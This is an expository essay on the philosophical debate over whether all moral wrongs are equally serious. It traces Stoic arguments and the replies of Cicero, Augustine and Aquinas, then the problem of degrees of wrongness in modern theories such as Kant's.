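# Whether All Wrongs Are Equally Serious, and What Follows for Calling People Good or Bad

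## What it means for wrongs to be equal or unequal

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether some moral wrongs are more serious than others. Suppose one person promises to have lunch with a friend and then stays at home for no good reason, while another kills a neighbour for his money. Both act wrongly, but most people, including most moral philosophers, would say the killer does something far worse. The best-known exceptions are some of the Stoics of ancient Greece and Rome, who held that all moral wrongs are equal.

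The disagreement also affects how to judge people, since an opinion about what someone did easily becomes an opinion about what sort of person he is. It matters a good deal for anyone who had only bad options and chose the least harmful. If all wrongs are equally serious, it is hard to see what that person gained morally by choosing carefully.

A *wrong* is an act that morality forbids, all things considered. On the *flat view*, all wrongs are equally serious, including the missed lunch and the killing. On the *graded view*, some wrongs are more serious than others. A single pair in which one wrong is worse than the other would refute the flat view and establish the graded view, so a defender of the graded view can admit that many pairs of wrongs cannot be ranked. For example, betraying a friend and committing tax fraud might be *incomparable*, meaning that neither is worse and yet they are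 not exactly equal.

The flat view holds only that all wrongs are equally serious. Its defender can still grant that death is a far greater loss than a wasted lunch hour, and that a killer is a more dangerous neighbour than someone who forgets appointments.

### Four judgments about one act

People tend to conflate whether an act was wrong, how serious the wrong was, how much blame the person deserves, and what kind of character they have.

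Whether an act is wrong depends on everything that counts for and against it. If the first person had missed lunch to drive an injured stranger to hospital, they would still have broken a promise. Breaking a promise is a *wrong-making feature*, a property that counts towards making an act wrong, but here the stranger's need would outweigh it, so the act would not be wrong.

The *seriousness* of a wrong is how grave the act is, apart from the state of mind of the person who did it. Thomas Hurka (2019), in *More Seriously Wrong, More Importantly Right*, contrasts killing from sadistic hatred with killing from excessive anger at injustice. On many views the sadist deserves more blame. But if motives don't affect wrongness, as some philosophers think, the difference in blame is no reason to call the sadist's killing a graver wrong. Mason (2025), however, argues in *Degrees and Demands* that intention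 is central to the notion of wrongness. If that is right, seriousness and blame are harder to separate.

*Blameworthiness* is how much blame a person deserves for an act, given its seriousness and the person's motives, knowledge and control. A nurse who injects a patient from a vial that the manufacturer mislabelled may kill him and deserve no blame. In *What Is an Excuse?*, Kelly examines cases of this general kind, in which someone acts wrongly but is not to blame, and proposes that different criteria guide judgments of wrongness and blameworthiness. People may also be blameworthy for acts that are not wrong, as *Blameworthiness and Wrongness* (2011) argues. A possible example is a man who gives a colleague a medicine the colleague needs, believing it to be poison. If wrongness depends on the facts and not on the man's beliefs, he may have done nothing wrong, though he plainly deserves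 blame.

*Character* is a person's lasting dispositions to care, choose and act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) distinguishes theories that assess choices from theories that assess what kind of person someone is. A single choice is often weak evidence of character, since someone can break one promise in a lifetime of keeping them.

These distinctions affect how far anyone can trust a strong reaction to the opening pair. Hurka suggests testing the seriousness of a wrong by asking how much guilt the person should feel, or how much blame and punishment the person deserves. He warns that motives skew this test, because more serious wrongs often come from worse motives, and a bad motive can prompt shame, which mixes with guilt about the act. In the opening pair, the neighbour's killer was greedy, while the absent friend was perhaps only lazy. A fairer comparison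 would give both people the same state of mind, such as calm, fully informed indifference to what they owed someone else. Believers in the graded view say the killing would still be the graver wrong.

### Being over six feet tall

One argument for the flat view is that "wrong" means not permitted, and an act is either permitted or not, so no act can be more wrong than another. Hurka accepts this conclusion but denies that it makes all wrongs equally serious, and he explains why with a comparison to height.

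Hurka compares being wrong to being over six feet tall. A person either is or isn't over six feet, but someone who is six feet ten is over by more than someone who is six feet one, because the yes-or-no property comes from drawing a line on a graded one, height. In this comparison, the features that make acts right or wrong correspond to height, being wrong corresponds to being over six feet, and being *seriously* wrong corresponds to being over six feet by a given amount. The missed lunch and the killing can therefore both be simply wrong, even though the killing is a much more serious wrong.

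This shows that the two kinds of property can coexist, but not that wrongs differ in seriousness. The comparison works only if the verdict that an act is wrong depends on something that varies by degrees, as height does, and someone who thinks all wrongs are equally serious can deny this. The comparison also leaves open how to measure seriousness when an act has both good and bad features, a question to which Hurka himself considers rival answers.

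Some philosophers would not make Hurka's concession. Sinhababu (2018), in *Scalar Consequentialism the Right Way*, holds that rightness and wrongness themselves vary on a continuous scale. Mason thinks that moral demands can vary in force. In Mason's example, a parent who says "you must do your homework tonight" means it sincerely, but with much less force than a warning not to accept friend requests from strangers online. It makes little difference to the graded view which of these accounts is correct, since each allows a killing to be worse than a missed lunch.

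The graded view concerns only how wrongs compare with other wrongs. In *Ethics in the Gray Area*, Peterson defends a different hypothesis, that some acts are somewhat right and somewhat wrong at once and so fall in a grey area. Peterson points out that someone can call murder more wrong than speeding without accepting any such grey area, because both acts may be wrong without qualification.

Ordinary language tends to treat wrongness as a matter of degree. Faroldi and Soria Ruiz (2017), in *The Scale Structure of Moral Adjectives*, applied linguists' tests to words such as "cruel" and "despicable". It makes sense to say that an act was despicable but could have been more so, whereas it is odd to say that a glass is full but could be fuller. The moral words therefore behave like "tall", which applies to anything past some threshold, except that their threshold does not change with the comparison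 group. A child can be tall for a five-year-old, but an act is hardly "not despicable for a vile person". This evidence is only about words, and the Stoics knew that they were contradicting common speech, but it does show that the graded view needs no special vocabulary.

### Duties, outcomes and what varies underneath

Moral theories differ on what underlies the verdict that an act is wrong, the role height plays in Hurka's comparison. Two broad approaches recur in the arguments about equal wrongs.

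A *deontological duty* is a duty other than producing the best outcome, such as the duty not to kill or the duty to keep a promise. Deontologists typically say that a surgeon must not kill one healthy person to save five dying patients with that person's organs, even though more people would live.

*Consequentialism* is the family of views that hold that the rightness of an act depends only on its consequences, or on the consequences of something related to it, such as a rule. In its simplest form, it would require the surgeon to kill if no other effects mattered. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism*, classic utilitarians, who count only pleasure and pain, think that breaking a promise is wrong because of its effects on other people, and that the fact that someone promised doesn't matter in itself.

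Deontologists can say that wrongs vary with the stringency of the duty violated, since the duty not to kill is more stringent than the duty to turn up for lunch. Degrees fit consequentialism even more readily, because the amount of good an act produces is naturally a matter of degree (Norcross 2006). In *Consequentialism with Wrongness Depending on the Difficulty of Doing Better*, Gustafsson (2016) gives the example of a choice among three acts whose consequences have values of 100, 99 and 0. If only the best act is right, the other two are both wrong. But the act worth 99 falls short by one unit and the act worth 0 by a hundred, so it seems reasonable to call the act worth 0 more wrong.

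### Order, differences and ratios

Gustafsson's numbers carry more information than a ranking, and some arguments about wrongs depend on that extra information. *Measurement in Science*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, credits the usual classification of scales to the psychophysicist S. S. Stevens. Three kinds of scale in that classification matter here.

An *ordinal* scale gives only order. The Mohs scale ranks minerals by hardness from 1 to 10, but the step from 3 to 4 need not equal the step from 8 to 9. An *interval* scale also gives the sizes of differences. A difference of ten degrees Celsius is the same anywhere on the scale, but something at 60°C is not twice as hot as something at 30°C, because the zero is arbitrary. A *ratio* scale, such as length, has a true zero, so multiples make sense. A four-metre plank is twice as long as a two-metre one.

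Stating the graded view requires only a ranking of wrongs by seriousness. Hurka ranks murder above stealing a car, and stealing a car above breaking a promise to have lunch. Choices under risk require more than a ranking. In a case Hurka takes from the philosopher Frank Jackson, a doctor has three treatments. One will cure the patient completely and another will kill him, but the doctor cannot tell which is which, and each is equally likely to be the lethal one. The third is safe and cures him almost entirely. Judged by the facts alone, the safe treatment is certain to be wrong, because one of the others would cure him completely. Even so, the doctor should obviously choose it. Hurka reports Peter Graham's explanation that a conscientious doctor tries to minimize the expected seriousness of the wrong.

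Suppose the complete cure counts as 0, the slight shortfall of the safe treatment as 1, and killing the patient as 100. Gambling on one of the two unknown treatments then has an expected seriousness of half of 100, or 50, against 1 for the safe treatment. If killing counts as 1.5 instead, the order of the three outcomes stays the same, but the gamble comes to 0.75 and looks better than the safe treatment. So the doctor cannot decide from a ranking alone and needs to know how much worse killing is than the slight shortfall.

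People use ratios when they say that one wrong is so many times as serious as another, or wonder whether enough broken promises could together be as serious as a killing. Hurka thinks that intuition gives at least rough ratios, and that the duty not to murder is more than ten times as strong as the duty not to break a promise. Faroldi and Soria Ruiz are more doubtful. People do say "twice as cruel", but they may be speaking loosely, and cruelty has no standard unit that would make the phrase exact. They add that cruelty does not always sum. It may be cruel to make someone run in the heat and cruel to make him run in the rain, yet running in the heat and the rain together might be quite pleasant. This example is evidence against adding up the features of a single act, but it does not settle whether separate wrongs, done on different days to different people, can be summed.

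### From the act to the person

Judging a person by what he did takes several steps. The first is to decide whether the act was wrong, and the second is to estimate how serious the wrong was. How much blame he deserves depends partly on that seriousness, along with his motives, knowledge and control. The blame he deserves for this act and others is some evidence of his character. An overall judgment of him as a good person, a bad one, or something in between rests on his character and perhaps also on his record of deeds.

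Everyone can agree that missing lunch with a friend and killing someone are both wrong. On the flat view, an act's being wrong already settles how serious it is, so the two acts are equally serious. Any difference in blame between the killer and the absent friend must then come from their states of mind.

The consequences are most troubling in a *tradeoff case*, a choice in which every option under consideration does or allows some harm or breaks some duty. Suppose a gang threatens two bank clerks. Each can hand over a customer's savings or the customer's home address, and each knows that the gang will kill the customer if it learns where he lives. One clerk gives up the savings, which is the *lesser evil*, the least bad option. The other gives up the address. The threats are frightening but not grave enough to justify either choice, so both clerks act wrongly. On the graded view, the clerk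 who gave up only the savings did the less serious wrong and, other things equal, deserves less blame. On the flat view, the two wrongs are equally serious. If the clerks were also equally frightened, equally well informed and equally free to refuse, they seem to deserve equal blame. If blame is the only guide to character, the clerk who gave up the savings then counts as no better a person than the clerk who gave up the address.

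That conclusion does not follow from the flat premise alone. It also assumes that taking the lesser evil was wrong at all, which the flat premise does not establish, because it covers only how wrongs compare with each other. And it assumes that the clerks do not differ in any way that affects blame or character. But the one who handed over the savings may have chosen to do so because he cared whether the customer lived. Someone could therefore think him the better man while holding that the two wrongs are equal.

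How to grade people overall is a separate question from whether all wrongs are equal. The *two-grade view of persons* holds that everyone is either good or bad, with no degrees between. Someone could accept that view and still think wrongs differ finely in seriousness, or hold that all wrongs are equal and still grade people by how many they commit.

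## The Stoic argument that all wrongs are equal, and the replies to it

Zeno of Citium, who founded the Stoic school in Athens around 300 BC, held that all wrongs are equal. So did his pupil Persaeus and a later head of the school, Chrysippus. No complete book by any of them survives, so their reasons come from later writers. The ancient biographer Diogenes Laërtius gives the shortest version, translated in *Wisdom from the Early Stoics, Zeno of Citium 74* (2025). The Roman statesman Cicero gives a longer defence in the third of his *Stoic Paradoxes*, which Webb (1985) translated with a commentary in *Cicero's Paradoxa stoicorum*.

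Cicero argued both for and against the Stoic doctrine that all wrongs are equal. When he defended Lucius Murena against a prosecution by the Stoic Cato, he mocked it, telling the court that on Stoic principles needlessly killing a chicken is as great a crime as strangling one's father. He tried to make the doctrine convincing in the *Paradoxes*, then attacked it again in *De Finibus*, a dialogue about the highest good. There he tells Cato that he had aimed the Murena speech at an unphilosophical audience and that they must now be more precise.

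### Falsehoods, Canopus and the crossed line

Diogenes gives the simplest Stoic argument in a sentence. No truth is truer than another, so no falsehood is more false than another, and in the same way no wrong is more of a wrong than another. Written out, the argument is:

1. No falsehood is more false than any other.
2. Wrongs stand to right conduct as falsehoods stand to truth.
3. Therefore no wrong is more wrong than any other.

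The ancient anthologist Stobaeus preserves a Stoic illustration of the claim that all wrongs are equal, printed in Arnim's *Stoicorvm vetervm fragmenta* (1903). The statements "It is always night" and "A centaur is alive" are equally false. In an example from Gerson's study of the doctrine, *Isa Ta Hamartemata*, 5 and 6 are equally false answers to 2 + 2, although 5 is nearer to 4.

Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, used arithmetic to support the opposite conclusion, that wrongs are not all equal. In *That neither all Good Works nor all Sins are Equal*, a chapter of his *Summa contra Gentiles*, he says that a calculation that gives 5 instead of 3 is less false than one that gives 100.

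The two examples are compatible, because Gerson is comparing truth values and Aquinas is comparing the sizes of errors. If a bridge can carry only 49 tonnes, an engineer who says it can carry 50 and one who says it can carry 500 have both said something false, but the second mistake is far more likely to kill a lorry driver. Someone who holds the graded view can accept everything the Stoics say about truth values. The Stoics need to show that the seriousness of a wrong is like the truth value of a statement and unlike the size of an error, but they only assume this in their second premise.

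Diogenes adds a comparison with distance. A man a hundred furlongs from Canopus, a city in Egypt, and a man one furlong away are equally not in Canopus. In the same way, people who commit greater and lesser wrongs are equally off the path of right conduct. Gerson imagines a traveller who sets out a few degrees off the right road and is then on a wrong road as much as if he had walked in the opposite direction, but he admits that "as much as" begs the question. Whether a man is in Canopus is a yes-or-no matter, but it depends on his distance from the city, just as whether he is over six feet tall depends on his height. The man one furlong away will arrive in a few minutes. Diogenes's mention of "greater" and "lesser" wrongs suggests that the Stoics also thought wrongs varied in some way and denied only that this affected whether someone had reached right conduct.

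In the third Paradox, Cicero compares doing wrong to crossing a line. Once someone has crossed, the fault is complete, and going further adds nothing to the fault of crossing. He supports this with an argument about permission:

1. An act is wrong because it is not permitted.
2. Not being permitted is always one and the same thing, never greater or smaller.
3. Therefore all wrongs are equal.

Aquinas replies in *Whether all sins are equal?*, an article of his *Summa Theologiae*, that an act is unlawful because of some disorder in it, so an act with more disorder is more unlawful. A defender of the graded view does not have to accept that unlawfulness comes in degrees, because Hurka's comparison with height answers the argument without that assumption.

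In the *Summa contra Gentiles*, Aquinas grants that some lines work as the Stoics say. A boxer who steps outside the ring loses, however far he steps. A court that has forbidden people to cross a boundary treats all trespassers alike, however far they went. Crossing such a boundary is bad only because someone has forbidden it, so going further is no worse. Aquinas compares this to a white body that happens to be musical. A whiter one need not be more musical, because its colour has nothing to do with its music. But he thinks departing from virtue is bad in itself, so a greater departure is worse.

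Modern rules differ in whether it matters how far someone goes past the line. A footballer ten metres offside is no more offside than one who is offside by a few centimetres. The maximum dose on a bottle of painkillers is also a sharp line, but it is there because the drug becomes more dangerous as the dose rises, so taking fifty tablets too many is much worse than taking one too many. A Stoic who argues that all wrongs are equal because doing wrong is like crossing a line would have to show that moral prohibitions are like the offside rule. The prohibition of violence looks more like the dose limit, since a beating does more harm than a shove, and a killing does more harm than a beating.

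In *De Finibus* Cicero discusses one further image and finds an ambiguity that affects all the images. The Stoics say that if none of several lyres is tuned well enough to keep the harmony, all are equally out of tune, and that wrongs are equal in the same way because they all depart from what is right. Cicero replies that it is equally true of every lyre that it is out of tune, but it does not follow that every lyre is out of tune to the same extent. He adds that every case of avarice is equally a case of avarice, yet some people are more avaricious than others.

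Graver (2004), in *Stoics on the Differentiation of Character*, helps to explain why the Stoics liked such images. They held that some conditions can increase or decrease and that others, including virtue and the straightness of a stick, cannot. A stick is either straight or not, so all bent sticks are equally not straight, but one can still be more bent than another.

### The pilot's cargo

The images so far concern only whether an act is wrong. The Stoics also had a comparison that gives a reason for ignoring the size of the harm. If a pilot wrecks a ship through bad steering, Cicero says in the third Paradox, it makes some difference to the loss whether the cargo was gold or straw, but no difference to the pilot's incompetence. He concludes that we should measure wrongs by people's faults and not by how things turn out. The reasoning seems to be:

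1. A pilot's mistake is only as bad as the incompetence it shows, whatever the cargo.
2. Doing wrong is a mistake in living, as bad steering is a mistake in sailing.
3. Therefore a wrong is only as bad as the fault it shows in the person, whatever harm it does and whoever suffers it.

In the version that Cicero attacks in *De Finibus*, the Stoics infer that a man who beats his parent and a man who unjustly beats a slave do equal wrong. Cicero answers that the cargo is irrelevant to the art of steering, because a pilot steers the same way whatever is in the hold. But the difference between a parent and a slave is relevant to duty, and a person can and should understand it. A modern reader will reject the idea that beating a slave matters less, but Cicero's reply does not depend on that idea. It requires only that we should consider what we owe people, and what our acts will do to them, when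 we act.

Cicero also argues that the cargo matters even at sea. When a pilot wrecks a ship through carelessness, the offence is worse, on Cicero's view, if the ship carries gold than if it carries straw, because every art requires ordinary prudence as well as its own special skill. This seems right when the pilot knows what he is carrying. If he knows that a hundred passengers are asleep below and steers as carelessly as he would with a load of straw, he is ignoring a much stronger reason to take care.

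The comparison is more convincing when the pilot does not know what his ship is carrying. If two such pilots, equally careless, hit the same rock, and one loses a fortune while the other loses some straw, the difference may seem to be only luck. That conclusion does not extend to the killer and the absent friend in the opening pair of cases, because the man who kills his neighbour for money knows that he is taking a life.

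Even if the pilot argument succeeded, it would show only that a wrong is as bad as the fault behind it. Some faults might be worse than others, so the Stoics also needed to argue that all the faults are equal in order to establish the flat view.

### From equal virtues to equal vices

Cicero offers that argument in the third Paradox, where he begins with virtue. Suppose someone has taken charge of ten pounds of gold with no witness present, and gives it back when he could safely have kept it. If he would not have done the same with ten thousand pounds, Cicero says, he is not a good man. Virtue is complete and constant agreement with reason. Nothing can make it more of a virtue, and if anything is missing it is no longer virtue at all. The argument then continues:

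1. All virtues are equal.
2. If all virtues are equal, all vices are equal.
3. Wrongs come from vices and are as bad as the vices they come from.
4. Therefore all wrongs are equal.

A Stoic comparison from another part of *De Finibus*, which Arnim also prints, makes the first premise easier to accept. If the merit of a boot lies in fitting the foot, a large boot that fits is no better than a small one that fits. Perhaps virtues are equal in the same way. But a boot can be slightly tight or several sizes too big, so the equality of boots that fit doesn't show that boots that don't fit are equally bad. The second premise is therefore the weak one. Aquinas rejects it because, he argues, virtues are connected with one another and vices are not.

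In AD 415 Augustine, the bishop of Hippo in North Africa, wrote to the scholar Jerome (*Letter 167*) about a verse in the biblical Letter of James, which says that anyone who keeps the whole law but offends in one point "is guilty of all". James had been criticizing people who offer a rich visitor a good seat and tell a poor one to stand. Augustine asks whether someone who does this is really guilty of murder, adultery and sacrilege as well.

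Many ancient philosophers would have found the verse less strange than it sounds, because they thought anyone who has one virtue has them all. In their view, no one could be prudent while being cowardly or unjust, or courageous without being prudent. Augustine replies that even if this were true, it would not follow that all sins are equal. He argues that nothing is right where there is no virtue, but that one bad act can still be worse than another.

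Augustine points out that a person can have one vice without having them all. A virtue often has two opposing vices, one its plain opposite and the other a counterfeit of it. For courage these are cowardice and rashness, and some people have only one of the two. The Roman conspirator Catiline endured cold, hunger and thirst to an almost incredible degree. Augustine denies that this was courage, since Catiline was plotting against his own country, but he admits that it would be hard to persuade anyone that it was cowardice. So one person may have more vices than another, and this is consistent with the unity of virtue.

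Augustine also doubts that the virtues always come together. A wife who is faithful for religious reasons surely has a real virtue, even though she has some faults. The Stoics compared people who are making moral progress to drowning men, who cannot breathe whether they are a hand's breadth below the surface or far down. Augustine prefers to compare them to someone walking out of a deep cave, who has more light with every step, because this image agrees better with Scripture. That reason will not persuade everyone, but the cave is also the better comparison because partial improvement makes a difference. A habitual liar who tells half as many lies, for example, already deceives people less often.

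Augustine solves the puzzle about James by arguing that all the commandments depend on love of God and neighbour, and every sin violates that love. Anyone who sins is therefore guilty of breaking what the whole law depends on. But someone who sins more gravely, or in more respects, violates love more and so is guiltier. This reasoning does not depend on Augustine's theology. If every wrong were a failure of respect for other people, for example, some wrongs could still show much less respect than others.

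In the last part of his reply to Cato in *De Finibus*, Cicero attacks the claim that vices are equal by pointing to actual people. He holds that Lucius Tubulus, a notoriously corrupt judge, was worse than Publius Scaevola, who brought the motion against Tubulus. He also rejects the assumption that wrongs are only as bad as the vices behind them. He says some wrongs are more serious than others because they concern more important things.

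The equality of virtues also has the odd consequence that virtuously enduring a fly's bite may be as great an achievement as courage in battle. Chrysippus wrote that it would be absurd to praise someone for enduring a fly's bite, even when the act came from virtue. The Greek writer Plutarch used this remark against the Stoics in *De Stoicorum repugnantiis*, his essay on their contradictions. A Stoic could answer that praise depends on difficulty as well as virtue, but it is awkward to call two acts equally good while holding that it would be ridiculous to praise one of them.

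### A failure of reason that is whole or absent

Gerson thinks the doctrine makes more sense once we understand the Stoics' theory of the mind. They defined a wrong (*hamartema*) as something done contrary to right reason. The term covered feelings such as terror and distress as well as acts, but not honest mistakes. Someone who mistakes one man for another at a distance, or overestimates his own strength while trying to rescue a drowning man, has reasoned badly about a fact but has not gone against reason.

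According to Gerson, people go against reason when they treat "good for me" as separate from "good". He describes a man who is deciding whether to do his civic duty or please himself, and who does his duty because he hopes for a reward. The Stoic sage, a perfectly wise person, would have done the same. On the Stoic view the man's act is still a hamartema, or wrong act, because he has weighed his own good against everyone else's as though they were different things, and following reason only when it suits him does not count as following it.

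The Stoics could treat this failure as complete because they thought, as Socrates had, that reason is the soul's only source of action. They held that anger is itself a false judgment, so someone who lashes out in anger is reasoning badly, rather than reasoning well and being overpowered by a passion. Plato divided the soul into three parts, so he could recognize degrees of wickedness according to how far desire or anger had taken over. Gerson reports that some later Stoics adopted Plato's division and apparently gave up the equality of wrongs along with the older psychology. Diogenes Laërtius names two Stoics who denied that wrongs are equal, Heraclides of Tarsus and Athenodorus, but does not record their reasons.

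Aquinas objects to the assumption that every wrong is a complete failure. He says the Stoics thought of a sin only as a privation, a lack of the order that reason requires. Some privations are total, such as death and darkness. A man is as dead the day after he dies as he is a year later, and once one shade has shut out all the light, more shades do not make a house darker. But a privation can also be partial, as in sickness. A sick person has lost only some of the balance that makes a body healthy, or he would be dead, and how sick he is depends on how much remains. Aquinas classes sins with sickness, because an act with no rational order left in it could not take place.

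This last claim is hard to assess, but an example makes the general point plausible. One burglar waits until a family has gone out because he does not want to hurt anyone. Another breaks in while they are at home and is ready to shoot them. Both act against reason in the Stoic sense, since each puts his own gain before everyone's good. But the burglar who waits still responds to an important reason that the other ignores.

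A Stoic might answer that what matters is whether someone's beliefs are fully coherent, and coherence, as Graver puts it, is "like pregnancy, not a matter of degree". One contradiction makes a set of beliefs inconsistent, but one inconsistent set may need a single correction and another may need hundreds. The Stoics recognized traits that vary in strength, including tendencies to envy or grief and entrenched false beliefs about what is worth pursuing. Graver compares their view to the way the sea floor rises and falls although all of it is equally underwater. So they could say that one person's reasoning was worse than another's, but they did not think these differences affected anyone's overall moral standing.

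The psychology also does not imply the flat view as defined here. The man who did his civic duty for a reward may have done nothing that morality forbids. The Stoics called an appropriate act a *kathekon*, and they allowed that an unwise person could perform one, though not from the right state of mind. Equality among hamartemata is therefore mainly a claim about the condition of the people acting. It implies that a man who pays his debts for selfish reasons and a man who commits murder both fail to live by reason, but it does not imply that their acts are equally grave.

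### Equal but not alike

According to Stobaeus, the Stoics called wrongs equal but not alike. They held that every wrong comes from vice and involves the same sort of judgment, but that wrongs differ in quality because their outward circumstances differ. Stobaeus also reports that some wrongs, but not others, come from a hardened disposition that is difficult to cure. Gerson infers that liars and murderers may need different punishments if the aim of punishment is reform. A hardened liar might even need more punishment than a less hardened murderer.

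Cicero makes a larger concession in the third Paradox, where he imagines someone asking whether it matters if a man kills his father or a slave. He first answers that nobody can judge such acts without knowing the reasons for them. The people of Saguntum, a Spanish city that Hannibal besieged, preferred their parents to die free rather than live as slaves, and Cicero thinks it would be wrong to call them parricides. But he grants that there is a difference when both killings are unjust. Someone who kills a slave does one wrong, while someone who kills his father does many, because he wrongs the man who gave him life, fed him, taught him, and gave him a place in a home and a state. Cicero concludes that the man who kills his father deserves a greater punishment.

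This looks like the graded view again. Suppose that each broken duty counts as one unit, and that killing a slave breaks only the duty not to kill unjustly. Killing a father breaks that duty and, on Cicero's list, at least four more, so it counts as at least five units. If a wrong is an *act* that morality forbids, as it is here, the two wrongs are unequal even though each broken duty counts the same. A Stoic could say that killing a father involves more wrongs, none of them more serious than the single wrong of killing a slave, just as five men of equal height are no taller than one. But Cicero uses the number of broken duties to decide how much punishment the killer deserves, and that is one of the main reasons people want a measure of seriousness.

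Counting wrongs also makes it possible to defend the lesser evil without ranking duties. In the earlier example of the two bank clerks, the one who hands over the savings fails to protect a customer's property, while the one who hands over the address betrays a confidence and helps a gang kill the customer. If betraying the confidence and helping the gang count as separate wrongs, the first clerk commits fewer wrongs, even if no broken duty is worse than another.

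However, counting broken duties works badly as a general method. Someone who borrows money from a friend, lies about it and never pays it back may break three duties (honesty, gratitude and promise-keeping), while someone who murders a stranger may break only one. By that count the borrower has done the worse thing, which is hard to believe. The totals also depend on how finely we divide the duties. Cicero divides what a son owes his father into several parts, but a slave may also have taught or fed the man who kills him, and may have children who depend on him. We could give the duty not to kill more weight than the duty to repay a loan, but then breaking some duties is more serious than breaking others, so the view that all wrongs are equal is false for individual duties too.

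### What equal seriousness would require

The arguments from falsehood, Canopus, the crossed line and the lyres show at most that every wrong really is a wrong, which implies nothing about how serious each one is. Rönnedal (2016), in *Transgressions Are Equal, and Right Actions Are Equal*, confirms this with a formal model in which two acts are both forbidden but one is better than the other.

The arguments from the pilot and from equal vices could show that all wrongs are equally serious only if the seriousness of a wrong depends entirely on the failure of reason behind it, and that failure is equally great in every wrong. If the harm done to the victim also counts, a killing can be worse than missing lunch with a friend even when the two people reasoned equally badly. If only the failure counts but it comes in degrees, a willingness to kill for money can be worse than a willingness to let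 a friend eat alone.

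## Modern moral theories that leave no room for degrees of wrongness

The Stoics argued openly that all wrongs are equal, but a modern theory can imply the same thing without mentioning it. Moral theories identify features that make acts wrong. If a theory names only one such feature, and an act either has it or lacks it, the theory seems to have nothing that could make one wrong worse than another. The reasoning is:

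1. Acts are wrong only because they have a certain feature.
2. One wrong can be more serious than another only by having more of the feature that makes it wrong.
3. No act can have more of this feature than another.
4. Therefore all wrongs are equally serious.

Sinhababu quotes an early version of this argument, which the Scottish philosopher David Hume gave in 1739. Some of Hume's opponents thought that vice consists in disagreement with moral truth. Hume objected that such disagreement has no degrees, so all vices would be equal. His argument is close to the Stoic argument from falsehood, except that the Stoics accepted the conclusion and Hume thought it refuted the theory.

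A yes-or-no verdict can be derived from a graded feature, as whether someone is over six feet tall can be derived from their height, but it is much harder to derive degrees from a yes-or-no feature like this one. In an example Sinhababu takes from the philosopher Rob Lawlor, someone who knows only who won a long jump competition cannot work out how far anyone jumped. Similarly, someone who knows only that two acts failed a moral test cannot work out which was worse.

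### Kant's two tests

The best-known theory with this problem comes from the eighteenth-century German philosopher Immanuel Kant. He held that all our duties rest on a single principle, the categorical imperative. He stated it in several ways, two of which work as tests.

The first test concerns a person's *maxim*, the principle on which he acts. Suppose a man ends a phone call by promising to have lunch with his friend on Friday, though he does not intend to go. His maxim is roughly "I will make a false promise whenever it is convenient." If everyone acted on this maxim, nobody would believe promises, and he could not end a call by making one. A situation in which everyone acts on his maxim is therefore self-contradictory, so his act is wrong.

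The man who kills his neighbour for money is a harder case, because Kant's interpreters disagree about whether and how his maxim contradicts itself. One suggestion is that he wants to live and enjoy the money, which he couldn't count on doing in a world where everyone killed for gain. If that is right, his maxim fails the test too. But it can't fail by more than the liar's, because, as Hurka points out in *More Seriously Wrong, More Importantly Right*, a situation is either self-contradictory or not.

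Kant recognized a second way for a maxim to fail. A world where everyone adopted the maxim of never helping others would contain no contradiction, but Kant thought nobody could consistently want to live in it, since anyone may need help. Perhaps failing in the first way is worse than failing in the second. Even so, there would be only two levels of seriousness, and the lying promise and the murder would be on the same one.

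Kant's second test forbids using a person merely as a means, without also treating them as an *end*, someone whose purposes matter. A customer uses a baker as a means to get bread, but not merely as a means, because the baker agrees to the sale and gains from it. The friend on the phone cannot agree to what the man is doing, because the lie works only if she doesn't know about it. The murdered neighbour did not agree to be killed. On this test both men use someone merely as a means, and the word "merely" leaves no room for degrees, because treating a person even slightly as an end is enough to pass.

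Hurka concludes that, on both tests, a lying promise to have lunch seems as seriously wrong as murder, and that it seems to deserve the same punishment, which for Kant was presumably death. He cites Calder's *Kant and Degrees of Wrongness* (2005) for the point that no violation of these strict duties can be more serious than another. Hurka thinks it counts significantly against a theory if it cannot make such distinctions.

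### Looking for degrees elsewhere in Kant

A Kantian can agree that both men fail the tests and still deny the second premise of the argument. On this view, the tests determine only whether an act is wrong, and how serious it is depends on something else. Sinhababu, who makes much the same objection as Hurka, acknowledges in a footnote that other parts of Kant's philosophy might support finer distinctions.

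One candidate is Kant's remark about conflicts of duty in *General Introduction to the Metaphysic of Morals*. He says two duties cannot conflict, because an act contrary to duty cannot be a duty. But he allows that two *grounds* of obligation can conflict, and says that the stronger ground then prevails. If someone breaks a promise to meet a friend for lunch in order to drive an injured stranger to hospital, the promise is one ground and the stranger's need is a stronger one, so the only actual duty is to help the stranger. If grounds differ in strength, it may be more serious to act against a strong one than a weak one. However, Kant does not explain there what makes one ground stronger than another, and the two tests don't help, because the liar and the killer fail them equally.

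Kant's theory of law suggests a possible measure. Frierson (2018) explains in *Another Look at Kant and Degrees of Responsibility* that Kant thought legal punishment should counteract acts that hinder other people's freedom. Some acts hinder freedom far more than others. The friend who waits in a restaurant loses an hour that she could have spent as she liked, while the neighbour loses every choice he would ever have made. By this measure, the murder is far worse than the lie, as most people would expect, but the measure depends on what happens to the victim, which neither test takes into account.

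Sinhababu suggests changing the second test instead, so that an act is wrong to the extent that it treats people as means. Someone who manipulates a colleague but makes some concessions to her goals would then act less wrongly than someone who makes none. But customers also treat bakers as means to some extent, and buying bread is not even slightly wrong.

### Could degrees of responsibility do the work?

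Kant did say that people can be more or less culpable for their transgressions. On his account, a transgression is more culpable if there were fewer natural obstacles to doing the right thing, so someone who acts wrongly after cool deliberation is more culpable than someone who does so in a passion. It is also more culpable if duty presented a greater obstacle to doing the wrong thing. Merit works the other way round. Someone who rescues a complete stranger at great personal sacrifice deserves particular credit, because the natural obstacles were large and the duty was comparatively weak.

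In *Kant and Degrees of Responsibility*, Saunders argues that Kant was not entitled to these judgments. He imagines two people who each steal a chicken, one of whom has been secretly drugged. The drugged thief seems less responsible, to a degree that depends on how much control the drug took away. A fourteen-year-old thief also seems less responsible than an adult.

Kant's theory of freedom makes degrees of responsibility hard to explain. He thought that natural causes determine everything we can observe, including human behaviour, but that people are still free because their freedom lies outside space, time and experience. In one of his examples, a man's temperament, circumstances and past explain why he told a malicious lie, yet the lie is "entirely his fault". A drug is another natural cause, so it is unclear how it could make anyone only partly free. Since nobody can observe this kind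 of freedom, it is also unclear how a judge could tell that one thief had less of it than another.

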